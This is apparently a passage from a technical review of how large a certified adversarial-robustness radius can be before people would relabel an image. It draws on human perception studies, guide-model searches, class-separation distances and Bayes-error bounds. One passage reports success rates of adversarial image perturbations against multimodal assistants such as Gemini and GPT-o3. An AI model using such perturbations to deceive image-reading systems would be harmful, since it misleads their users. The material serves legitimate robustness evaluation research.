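The size of the changes in the face study is less certain. Its budgets are fractions of 255, but Stable Diffusion, the image generator it attacks, takes pixel values from −1 to 1. On that scale 4/255 is two grey levels, rather than the four it would be on a scale from 0 to 1. For images altered at 4/255, Xu and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 59.95 decibels, which implies a root-mean-square change of about a quarter of a grey level. This is hard to reconcile with either scale, because each step of their attack changes pixel values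 by more than that.

They conclude that viewers performed at chance at 4/255, because 35% is close to one in three. Viewers could choose among three answers: the first image, the second, or "both images are the same". But if every pair contained an altered image, "the same" was always wrong. Someone who saw no difference would then score zero by answering "the same" and 50% by guessing between the two images. A score of 35% could therefore mean that viewers saw nothing, or that they saw the change in 35% of pairs and answered "the same" for the rest.

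The published figures still put limits on the share of pairs in which viewers saw the change. Suppose that viewers who see it answer correctly, and those who don't either pick a side at random or answer "the same". Lucky guesses can't outnumber unlucky ones on average, so the share is at least the proportion of correct answers minus the proportion of wrong ones, and at most the proportion of correct answers. This gives 0–35% at 4/255, 22–61% at 8/255 and 77–88% at 16/255. Xu and colleagues also convert the answers into perceptual scores of −0.39, 0.28 and 1.23, but these add little because they are close to Φ⁻¹ of the three accuracies.

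### Why the results differ

Most of the gap at 16/255 between Zhao and colleagues' 42% and Xu and colleagues' 88.3% may come from the difference in their tests. A hit rate of 42% with 2% false alarms gives a d′ of 1.85, so Zhao and colleagues' viewers were good at telling the images apart but reluctant to call one altered. The standard model predicts that they would get 90% of side-by-side choices right, close to the 88.3%. At 8/255, d′ is 0.88 and the model predicts 73%. The measured figure was 60.8%, but viewers could answer "same" when a guess might have been right, which would have lowered their score. The two studies used different images and attacks, so some of this agreement may be luck. Still, Zhao and colleagues' statement that 58% of their altered images at 16/255 "pass the human check" holds only for a reviewer equally reluctant to call an image altered.

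Reluctance doesn't explain why the bird survey found so much more detection at 8/255. Even if its viewers had flagged 30% of the clean photos, a hit rate of 80% would give a d′ of 1.37. They probably flagged far fewer, since they almost always missed changes of 1/255. Several features of the survey made detection easier:

- Each viewer saw the same photograph five times, once clean and once at each of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, so memory could stand in for the original.
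- The instructions included an example altered at 8/255.
- Four out of five images were altered, which rewards a readiness to answer "altered".
- Bird photographs often have smooth, out-of-focus backgrounds, where grain stands out.

The attacks also differed. At a budget of 8, the attack Zhao and colleagues tested made a root-mean-square change of 6.4 grey levels, less than the budget allowed. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

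### Running a detection test

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) controlled far more of the conditions in their laboratory study, *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They made 360 images by altering 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths each. Eighteen people, checked for colour blindness and sharpness of vision, sat about seven picture heights from a 27-inch monitor in a room with grey walls and controlled lighting. Each altered image appeared to the right of its original, and viewers then had about five seconds to rate the change from 1, "very annoying", to 5, "imperceptible". They trained on other images, worked in three sessions of at most 20 minutes, and never saw the same scene twice in a row.

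Viewing distance affects how visible a change is because the eye is less sensitive to very fine patterns. An image 299 pixels high, viewed from seven times its height, spans about 8 degrees of the visual field, or 37 pixels per degree. At half that distance there are about 18 pixels per degree, and pixel-level noise is easier to see because it appears coarser. In an online survey, the number of pixels per degree depends on each viewer's screen and seating position, and the browser may also rescale the image. An online test should at least fix the displayed size and prevent recompression.

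The right viewing time depends on the test's purpose. A test of what gets past a moderator should allow the few seconds a moderator has. A test meant to support label preservation should give viewers unlimited time and let them zoom in, because it has to measure the most that careful people can see.

The laboratory study included no identical pairs, so nobody knows how often its viewers would have reported a change that was not there. In the bird survey, showing each viewer each scene only once would have prevented the memory effect. The analysis also has to allow for differences between people and between images. The 780 answers per budget in the face study came from 26 people looking at 30 pairs, so they carry less information than 780 independent answers would.

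### How much visible change one bound allows

Two common measures compare an altered image with its original without human raters. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images in average brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when the images are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images into a trained neural network and measures the distance between its internal activations, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. LPIPS equals 0 for identical images and rises as they become more different.

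A short calculation with SSIM shows how little an L∞ bound fixes. If noise of standard deviation n has no relation to an image window whose pixel values have standard deviation s, the SSIM of the window is about

(2s² + c) / (2s² + n² + c),

where the usual constant c is 0.0009 on the 0–1 scale. Let the noise move every pixel value up or down by 8/255 at random. On a plain background, where s is zero, SSIM falls to 0.48. In a textured area with s = 0.1 it is still 0.96, because the texture hides the noise. If the attacker instead makes every pixel of a mid-grey area brighter by 8/255, SSIM is 0.998. All three changes have the same L∞ size and, over areas of equal size, the same L2 length.

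Measurements on real attacks vary too. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a set of images altered to fool detectors of AI-generated pictures and measured both quantities over the whole set. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

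Some images change more in LPIPS at 8/255 than others do at 16/255. An image one standard deviation above the mean at 8/255 has an LPIPS of 0.16, while an image one standard deviation below the mean at 16/255 has an LPIPS of 0.11. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these changes imperceptible, because neither measure establishes a visibility threshold.

People also see large differences between attacks with the same bound. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed each of ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. They told the participants that exactly half the images were altered, although all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered.

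| Attack | Root-mean-square change, grey levels | Images picked as altered |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 | 30% |

Viewers had to pick half the images, so these percentages rank the attacks but don't measure a visibility threshold. People picked AnyAttack far more often than SSA-CWA, even though SSA-CWA's changes were slightly larger in L2. The pattern of a change matters as well as its size, so replacing the L∞ bound with an L2 bound would not have ranked the attacks in the order people did.

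Comparisons across papers need matching budgets. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) compares ways of hiding where a street photograph was taken, and reports an LPIPS of 0.04 for one noise-based method, MM-PGD, and 0.27 for another, GeoShield. This nearly sevenfold difference can't all be attributed to the pattern of the noise unless the budgets were equal. A summary table gives MM-PGD's L∞ budget as 0.5, with no unit, which could mean half the range from black to white or half a grey level.

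The same comparison shows why neither measure can replace the label. VeilLens redraws parts of a photograph, such as street signs and distinctive buildings, so that they no longer reveal the location. GeoShield covers the picture with noise but leaves the signs and buildings in place. By both measures, VeilLens's images are closer to the originals, with an average LPIPS of 0.11 and SSIM of 0.92, compared with 0.27 and 0.85 for GeoShield's. In Fezza and colleagues' study, SSIM correlated closely with people's ratings (0.94). But the changes ranged from invisible to very annoying, and a high correlation over such a wide range doesn't show that SSIM can be used to find the point where a change becomes visible.

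### The case for invisibility as the criterion

If people cannot tell two images apart, they cannot consistently give them different labels. The test with a marked original therefore gives an upper bound on how much an alteration can reduce the share of people who choose the usual label. Let p be that share for the original and q the share for the altered image. Viewers could answer "different" whenever the second image seems to belong to another class. They would then flag 1 − q of the altered images and 1 − p of the identical ones, a difference of p − q. So if careful viewers, doing their best, flag altered images only five percentage points more often than identical ones, the share choosing the usual label can fall by at most five points. This method requires no list of classes and no decision about which labels are valid.

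Some attackers do have to keep their changes invisible. Redgrave and Czajka argue that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks, and that smaller ones are more dangerous, especially where a human operator could spot something wrong. An operator who sees strange noise can at least work out why the model failed. The people Xu and colleagues want to protect have a different reason to keep changes invisible, since they plan to publish the altered photographs themselves.

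### The case against it

A visible change to an image often doesn't change its correct label. A visibly grainy photograph of a gull still shows a gull, so a classifier that labels it as something else is wrong. If a developer sets the certified radius at the point where changes become visible, the model may misclassify many images that people still recognise easily.

Attackers need not stay below the threshold either, because many systems process images that nobody looks at. A larger budget helps the attacker. In tests against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the attack of Zhao and colleagues succeeded on 20% of images at 4/255, 69% at 8/255 and 94% at 16/255. OpenAI's GPT-o3 sometimes mentioned suspicious artifacts in its responses, but its final answers still matched the picture the attacker wanted it to see. Xu and colleagues cite earlier methods for protecting personal photographs that used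 budgets of about 25/255 and 32/255, even though appearance matters in that setting.

The argument about labels is also limited because a certificate applies to every change in the ball, while the studies tested only changes designed to fool a model. An attacker who wanted the change to be seen could use the same budget to draw a faint letter on a plain background. Around mid-grey, a shift of eight levels alters pixel values by about 6%, and under good conditions people can see broad stripes with a contrast of 1% or less. The budget would probably have to be about one grey level for every change in an L∞ ball to be invisible, and the precision of 8-bit images supports the same budget.

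A measured visibility threshold can therefore justify a small radius if the tester included the most conspicuous changes the budget allows and showed viewers the original. It is evidence that labels stay the same within that radius, but not that larger changes are harmless or that attackers will avoid them. It cannot justify 8/255, because viewers in both single-image studies detected changes of that size much more often than false alarms would explain. Justifying 8/255 for any set of images requires asking people what the altered images show.

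## Measuring how large a change alters the label people give

The labels people give altered images depend on which alterations the tester picks. A certificate covers every change within the certified radius, so the test has to include the changes most likely to turn one class into another, and these are hard to find.

### Why random noise is a poor test

Testing with random noise, the easiest alteration to make, can underestimate how much a change of a given size alters the labels people give. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked people to sort animal photographs of 224 × 224 pixels into nine classes. Random noise with an L2 length of 30, ten times the largest customary L2 radius for ImageNet, raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to the conference version, *Strong and Precise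 Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. When a suitable artificial neural network (ANN) chose changes of the same length, people stopped reporting the original class about 90% of the time.

The gap comes from the number of dimensions. These images have 150,528 pixel values, so a random change of length 30 typically moves an image only about 0.08 units (30/√150,528) along any direction fixed in advance. Suppose that moving an image 9 units in some direction would turn a dog into a cat. A random change that moved it that far in that direction would be 116 standard deviations from the average, so no feasible number of samples would include one.

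Ordinary adversarial examples can also give false reassurance. In the same experiment, changes designed to fool a standard network had very little effect on people, even at a length of 30. Blending in a photograph of another class and scaling the change down to fit the budget also had little effect.

### Searching with a guide model

People label images slowly and cannot say which pixel to change next, so a neural network, the guide model, does the searching. The tester picks an image x, a target class t and a budget ε, and then repeats the step

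δ ← Proj(δ − η∇L(f(x + δ), t)).

Here f is the guide, L is its error if t is the correct answer, and η is the step size. This is projected gradient descent aimed at a chosen class, and Proj keeps δ within the budget. Gaziv and colleagues used between 200 and 2,000 steps, depending on the budget. The tester then shows x + δ to people, who decide whether the class has changed.

The guide should be an adversarially trained network. A standard network's answer can change in response to faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so the search uses those patterns. Adversarial training makes the network insensitive to many of them, so the search has to add something more like fur or a beak. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models that predict brain responses. The adversarially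 trained models needed larger changes, but these were consistently interpretable.

The guide's training budget also matters. Gaziv and colleagues compared guides trained at L2 budgets of 1.0, 3.0 and 10.0. The guide trained at 1.0 had much less effect on people than the other two, and the one trained at 3.0 needed the smallest changes. But a guide doesn't have to be very robust by the usual measures. Attacking one defence from a blank image with "cat" as the target produces cat-like features, yet the attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11%.

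A search that tests a model's certificates has to be guided by a different model. The certified model's prediction is the same everywhere inside the certified ball, so it can't show when the search has reached an input that people would put in another class.

If people give x + δ a different valid label, the length of δ is an upper bound on the class-changing distance ε*(x). If they don't, the tester has learned little, because a better guide might find a shorter change that does alter the label. The search can therefore show that a radius is too large, but not that it is safe.

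The guide's answer cannot replace the human one either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each classified differently by two adversarially trained classifiers. Sixty people chose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers involved agreed with people about half the time, but the design guarantees that average, since exactly one of the two classifiers matches any given choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

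### Large budgets change what most people report

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and viewers then had unlimited time to pick one of nine classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. Some trials showed a blue circle or triangle instead, which an attentive person should always name correctly. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to calculate each person's rate of random answers, γ. If p is the true rate of some answer and p′ the observed one, then p′ = (1 − γ)p + γ/9, and solving for p corrects for the random answers. The average γ was only 4.9%, so the correction made little difference.

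At a budget of 30, searches using the best guide changed the label people gave in about 90% of reports when the only goal was to move the guide away from the original class. When the goal was a particular other class, people named that class 60% of the time.

The 60% is more relevant to class-changing distance than the 90%, which would also include images that had become unrecognisable, because viewers had no "none of these" button. Random guessing among nine classes would give the target only 11% of the time. Even if everyone who didn't see the target guessed at random, about 55% of reports would have to come from people who did see it. For a clean photograph, people choose each wrong class even less often, about 1.5% of the time on average, since the 11.6% error rate is spread over eight wrong classes.

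Changes with an L2 length well below 30 already affect people's choices. With the best guide, people chose the target more than 10% of the time once the L2 length passed about 9. Dividing an L2 length by √150,528 gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is easier to compare with other budgets.

| L2 length | Root-mean-square change, grey levels | What it corresponds to on a 224 × 224 image |
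|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | Largest customary ImageNet radius |
| 9 | 5.9 | People begin to report the target class (10%) |
| 12.2 | 8.0 | Corner of the L∞ ball of 8/255 |
| 30 | 19.7 | People report the target class 60% of the time |
| 132 | 87 | Median distance between two photographs in the dataset |

An L2 budget lets the search change some pixels by far more than the average, for example along the outline of an ear, so the third column does not show that changes within L∞ 6/255 affect people. Gaziv and colleagues also generated images under L∞ budgets and thought they looked comparable, but only by their own visual inspection. Their results at L2 radii of 3.0 or less give no sign that the customary ImageNet radii are too large. However, people needed about twice as large a change as a second network of the guide's type for the same disruption, so the guide had not found the changes to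 which people are most sensitive. A guide that matched people better might give a different result.

Elsayed and colleagues had earlier found that attacks on standard networks could mislead people who had little time to look. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, replied that the effects were small and that ordinary distortion, such as blur, might explain them. The later effects are far too large for the first criticism to apply, and the random-noise test partly addresses the second. Gaziv and colleagues also tested whether viewing time mattered. At a budget of 20, disruption stayed about the same up to 800 milliseconds, the longest time they tried.

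The effect also occurs without familiar test photographs. People named the target class 55% of the time when the search started from everyday pictures collected from the internet and social media, and 70% when it started from uniform noise. These are averages over images and targets, so they don't give the share of photographs that a majority would relabel. Gaziv and colleagues have released the guide models, the altered images and the individual reports, so readers can calculate that share.

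Later studies have extended the method more than they have repeated the experiment. *L-WISE* (2024) used guided changes to strengthen the correct class, so that people could recognise it more easily. In one picture, the changes added what looked like a second antelope in the foreground. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues moved from human reports to brain activity in macaques.

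### Two changes of the same size can differ greatly

The clearest comparison of harmless and harmful changes on smaller images comes from an older paper, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018), in which 399 people each labeled 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images with changes of similar size made to mislead people as well as the network. Nobody saw two versions of the same image, so participants could not rely on their memory of another version. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

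| Change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 length of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 (about 25/255) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

On CIFAR-10, both kinds of attack targeted the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Ordinary attacks kept SSIM, the similarity measure from the previous section, high, while misleading ones kept it low. At a budget of 25/255, this difference alone lowered accuracy from 79% to 36%. A developer who checked only ordinary attacks would badly underestimate how far attacks with the same budget can lower accuracy.

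People who give a wrong answer may have seen another class or no clear class at all. On MNIST, where a member of the team edited the digits by hand, people plainly saw another digit. They got only 3% correct, compared with 10% for guessing, and rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5. On CIFAR-10 at 25/255, their confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04, and they still got 36% correct, well above guessing. Many of those images had probably become ambiguous, and the search had not aimed at any particular class. For the labelling oracle, an ambiguous image is closer to "garbage" than to a new valid label.

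Both CIFAR-10 budgets are also large. The L∞ budget is three times the usual 8/255, and the L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard's 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people with smaller changes.

### What people see at 8/255

The best evidence at 8/255 comes from a study of why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained so low. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that set a new record on AutoAttack, the usual test, which combines four attacks. The network correctly classified 93.68% of ordinary test images and 73.71% under attack, leaving 2,629 failures among 10,000 images.

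Three members of the research team and GPT-4, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the clean versions. They could work at home or in the office over several days, in batches of 100, so brief exposure does not explain their mistakes.

The team then needed a rule for deciding whether an attacked image still showed its original class. Raters often guessed correctly with low confidence, so a single correct answer could be luck. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The rule is lenient, since an image counts as valid even when two of the three people misread it, if the third was right and confident. Four raters guessing blindly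 among ten classes would produce at least two correct answers about 5% of the time.

In 39% of the invalid images (about 284), the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. Their examples include a cat that came to look like a bird and a horse that came to look like a dog. The other invalid images did not clearly show anything. Only the deceptive images fit the definition of a class change, because their new label is valid.

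The team also estimated that an average person would score 90.46% on the attacked test set. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right, and added the 1,675 or so that people got right among the images the network got wrong. The same method gave 85.31% for GPT-4.

The attack accounts for only part of the remaining 9.5%. People scored about 64% on the attacked failures and about 25 percentage points higher on the clean versions, which means they mislabelled roughly one in nine of these images before any attack. The same method gives a score of about 97% on the clean versions, so the attack lowered people's score by six or seven percentage points. The rule for validity ignores people's answers on the clean images, so some of the 727 images were probably hard to read from the start. The 2,629 failures also include about 630 images that the network misclassified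 without any attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues used scaling laws, formulas that relate error to model size, training data and data quality, to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited resources. This is close to 90.46%, but the predicted ceiling depends on the formula. Their regression converts the limiting error to an accuracy of 90% for one formula and 87% for another. Similar ceilings also don't prove a common cause.

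Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, because the 7,371 correct answers are divided by 9,273 images instead of 10,000. This correction can only raise the score, since raters looked only at images the network got wrong. If a change within 8/255 makes a horse look like a dog and the network still answers "horse", that is an invariance-based error, but both scores count the answer as correct. Nobody checked how such changes could affect the 7,371 images counted as correct.

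The three raters belonged to the team whose network they were judging. Telling a horse from a dog in a tiny image takes no special expertise, so their familiarity with the data may matter less than their small number, which allows two people to form a majority. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images into a public quiz so that others could add labels. Their results apply to one dataset of very small images, and they say the effect on other benchmarks needs further study.

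The count is probably too low in another respect, because the attack was designed to fool the network and affected people only as a by-product. A search for changes that alter human labels, using several guides and every possible target class, should find at least as many. Even so, if most of the 284 deceptive images looked right before the attack, two or three in every hundred CIFAR-10 test images have a class-changing distance of at most 8/255.

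*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two more examples. Fort altered an image of a house so that the network classified it as a road, and an image of the sea so that the network classified it as a mountain, both within 8/255. A lecture audience in Lausanne mostly agreed with the network, but they chose from a short list of classes, and Fort doesn't report the vote counts or how the images were picked. Supporting the note's claim that such cases are "not infrequent" would require a count like the one Bartoldson and colleagues made.

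Fort mainly discusses an error that anyone searching for label changes could also make. The team that had attacked Fort's defence restarted each round of its search from the already altered image, and measured the budget from that image instead of the original. The total change grew from 8/255 after one round to about 16/255 after two and 24/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255 after twenty. The team acknowledged the mistake. A tester can catch such errors by comparing every final image with its original, preferably in the files that people will see.

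### When a certificate certifies a mistake

The horse photo altered to look like a dog is similar to the handwritten 3 edited into a 5. If people agree that the altered photo shows a dog, every model that labels the original a horse with a certified L∞ radius of 8/255 is wrong on the altered photo, because it must label that photo a horse too.

Let c be the certified accuracy on a test set at some budget, and s the share of images whose class can change within that budget. If c + s exceeds 100%, some certified images must also be ones whose class can change, and the model must misclassify some input within the budget of each. With s at about 3%, this would happen at any certified accuracy above about 97%. Certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is far below that, so overlap isn't inevitable yet, though it can still occur on individual images. A larger s would lower the threshold.

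Adversarial training at 8/255 can push a model towards such errors before anyone certifies it. Bartoldson and colleagues show an example in which an attack like those used in training turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while the training label remained "horse". Some newer training methods take changed labels into account.

The correct label for the altered picture depends on the task. If the task is to report what stood in front of the camera, "horse" remains correct, whatever people now see. That is a reasonable goal for a system likely to receive tampered images, but no classifier can reach it reliably from pixels alone, since a real dog could have produced much the same picture. A developer with this goal needs evidence of where the image came from. A developer who wants the model to give the label careful people would give has to choose a radius below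 the distance at which people change their answer. For some CIFAR-10 images, 8/255 is already too large.

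## Setting the radius from distances between classes

The easiest way to set a radius requires no human viewers. A developer measures the distance between every two images of different classes in a dataset, finds the smallest, called the class separation distance, and takes half of it as the safe radius. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this means comparing about 1.1 billion pairs, which a computer can do easily. The resulting radius is 27/255 in L∞, more than three times the customary 8/255. But people see a different class in some CIFAR-10 images altered by only 8/255, so half the class separation distance is not a safe radius.

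### The theory behind halving the distance

The theory comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which calls data r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. Balls of radius r around examples of different classes then don't overlap, so a classifier can give every point in every ball the label of that ball's centre.

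Yang and colleagues describe a classifier that measures the distance from an input to the nearest point of each class and returns the class with the smallest distance. If the data is r-separated, an input from class y starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After an attacker moves it by less than r, its own class is still less than r away and every other class is more than r away, so the classifier returns the same answer. It is therefore possible to have perfect accuracy and perfect robustness up to r on r-separated data. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust networks lose accuracy because of how people train them, not because accuracy and robustness conflict.

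They then measured the separation of four datasets in L∞. Two of these, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, have not appeared earlier in this report. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. The last column of the table is calculated from their measurements.

| Dataset | Usual radius, according to Yang and colleagues | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Half the distance between training images |
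|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 (94/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

Yang and colleagues summarise the separation between classes as 3 to 7 times the typical radii. That range leaves out Restricted ImageNet, where the ratio is 36, and is based on the whole distance between classes, although their theorem uses half of it. Half the distance is 3.7 times their radius on MNIST, 3.4 times on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times on SVHN. Their MNIST radius is 0.1. With the customary 0.3, half the distance is only 1.2 times the radius.

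These figures exclude a few training images from two datasets. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 examples in SVHN: both copies of an image labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another image labelled as a 1 that is clearly a 5. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three photographs that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. With the duplicates left in, the separation of both datasets is zero.

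Removing labelling errors is reasonable, but its effect shows how fragile the measure is. A single pair among billions determines the result, and adding images can lower it but never raise it. The way the data are prepared may also affect it. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) remeasured the distances and got 0.235 for Restricted ImageNet instead of 0.180. For CIFAR-100, which has small colour photographs in 100 classes, they got 0.067. Half of that is about 8.5/255, barely above the customary budget.

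### Why half the distance is not a safe radius

The distance from x to a neighbour in another class is only an upper bound on the class-changing distance ε*(x), because a closer image of another class may exist outside the dataset, or someone may make one. The same is true of the distance to an altered image that people relabel.

Half the distance between classes is still too large a radius. Suppose the two closest images of different classes are 2r apart. An equal blend of the two is at most r from each. It can't have both labels, so within r the correct label changes for at least one of the images, either to another class or to "garbage". A radius that preserves every label in the dataset therefore has to be smaller than half the class separation distance, but the calculation doesn't show how much smaller. A developer can use it only to rule out radii that are too large.

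On MNIST, half the distance between classes is 0.369, yet people saw a different digit in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the images that Tramèr and colleagues altered by at most 0.3. Every test digit in the original dataset is at least 0.812 away from every training digit of another class.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns every input the data distribution can produce, while their measurements cover only samples from it. They argue that close images of different classes, if they exist, are too rare to appear in test sets. That is a good reason to expect high accuracy on ordinary images, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who can deliberately make a rare image or one that no camera would produce. Tramèr and colleagues point out that people agree on labels for many inputs that have zero probability under the data distribution.

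An experiment in the appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper is even stronger evidence against the rule. They assigned the labels at random and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between training images with different labels fell to 0.231 on MNIST and 0.125 on CIFAR-10, presumably because some very similar images now had different labels. Yang and colleagues take this drop as evidence that real classes are better separated than random ones. But half of each new distance (0.116 and 0.063) is still above the usual radius in their table, so the rule would allow a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 even with random labels.

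The average distances hardly depend on the labels. The mean distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. Fifty thousand images are very sparse in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and two unrelated photographs almost always differ a lot in at least one pixel value.

Park and colleagues tested how well these distances predict class by giving each test image the label of its nearest training image in L∞. This label was wrong for 21% of test images on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be wrong for 90%. (Their table labels these figures as accuracy, but their text treats them as error rates, which is the only plausible reading because the CIFAR-100 figure is 95%.) They argue that separation between classes is not enough and that images of the same class would also have to lie close together.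 In all five datasets they measured, two images of the same class can differ by the full range from black to white.

This doesn't refute the theorem, which establishes only that a suitable classifier exists. To show that ordinary networks can represent one, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 100% accuracy on unaltered images and 99.99% under attack at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). If that network is as robust as the attack suggests, it must also miss class changes like those Bartoldson and colleagues found within 8/255, despite its almost perfect score.

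### Half the distance as a noise level for tests

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, put the same distance to a more modest use. They work on the safety of machinery, where random disturbances matter more than attackers, and they wanted a noise level that didn't depend on anyone's guess about real disturbances. They chose half the class separation distance and defined a score,

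(accuracy with noise − accuracy without noise) / accuracy without noise.

The paper interprets a negative score as an avoidable loss, because in theory a classifier could withstand all noise of that size. A CIFAR-10 network trained without noise fell from 91.7% accuracy to 59.3% under random noise of up to 27/255, a score of −35%. A network trained with noise of up to 0.07 fell only from 88.6% to 88.3%.

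Such a large radius does less harm here than in a certificate, because random noise is much less likely than a deliberately chosen change to alter what people see. The radius also gives testers a common noise level for comparing classifiers on one dataset. But Siedel and colleagues found that accuracy did not suddenly collapse when the noise exceeded that level. They recommend testing with real disturbances when developers know them. They also describe a reliability model that relies on r-separation to divide the input space into cells that each have one correct class.

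The distance between classes was no help in choosing how much noise to train with. The rule of using half that distance suggests 0.106 for CIFAR-10, but the best accuracy in the whole experiment came from training noise of 0.02, and the best accuracy on clean images came from 0.01. These gains over training without noise were about a quarter of a percentage point and not statistically significant, whereas training at 0.106 reduced clean accuracy by almost six points. On a simple dataset with only two input values, the rule's value was too low, since the best training noise was 0.007, nearly the full distance.

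### The Bayes-error limit

Yang and colleagues see no obstacle in the data to perfect robust accuracy. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the data impose a limit far below 100%, even at small radii. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve,

β = E[1 − max_k p(k | x)],

where p(k | x) is the probability that input x belongs to class k. If 70% of the animals that could have produced a certain picture are cats and 30% are dogs, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time.

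Their argument has four steps:

1. A robust classifier has to give the label of each example to every point in the ball around it.
2. A point may lie in the balls of many examples and so receive several labels. Zhang and Sun represent this by spreading each example evenly over its ball, which blurs the distribution of every class.
3. Blurring can increase the overlap between classes but never reduce it, because one best guess for a whole neighbourhood cannot be right more often than a separate best guess at each point. The Bayes error therefore rises or stays the same.
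4. The best classifier for the blurred distribution has boundaries between its classes, and no input within ε of a boundary can be robust. Zhang and Sun add up the share of inputs near a boundary and the remaining overlap elsewhere, and subtract the total from 100%.

Suppose two equally common classes evenly fill the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 on a line, and ε is 0.1. The classes don't overlap, so the Bayes error is zero. Blurring makes them overlap between 0.9 and 1.1. The best boundary is at 1, and 10% of inputs lie within 0.1 of it, so certified accuracy can't exceed 90%, and the argument gives the right answer in this case.

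The formula can also give a wrong limit. If the second class instead fills the interval from 1.2 to 2.2, a classifier with its boundary at 1.1 is correct throughout the ball around practically every input, so 100% certified accuracy is possible, as the theorem about r-separated data implies. But blurring spreads the two classes until they meet at 1.1, and 2.5% of the blurred inputs lie within 0.1 of that boundary. The formula therefore gives a limit of 97.5%, which is too low because it counts blurred inputs near the boundary, whereas certified accuracy is a share of the original inputs.

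Zhang and Sun calculate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49% at an L∞ radius of 2/255, and they find that this limit falls as the radius grows. Their own certified network reached 60.12%, and the best published result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%.

#### Where the overlap comes from

The true distribution of each class is unknown, so Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every known example and adds the bumps together. With 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

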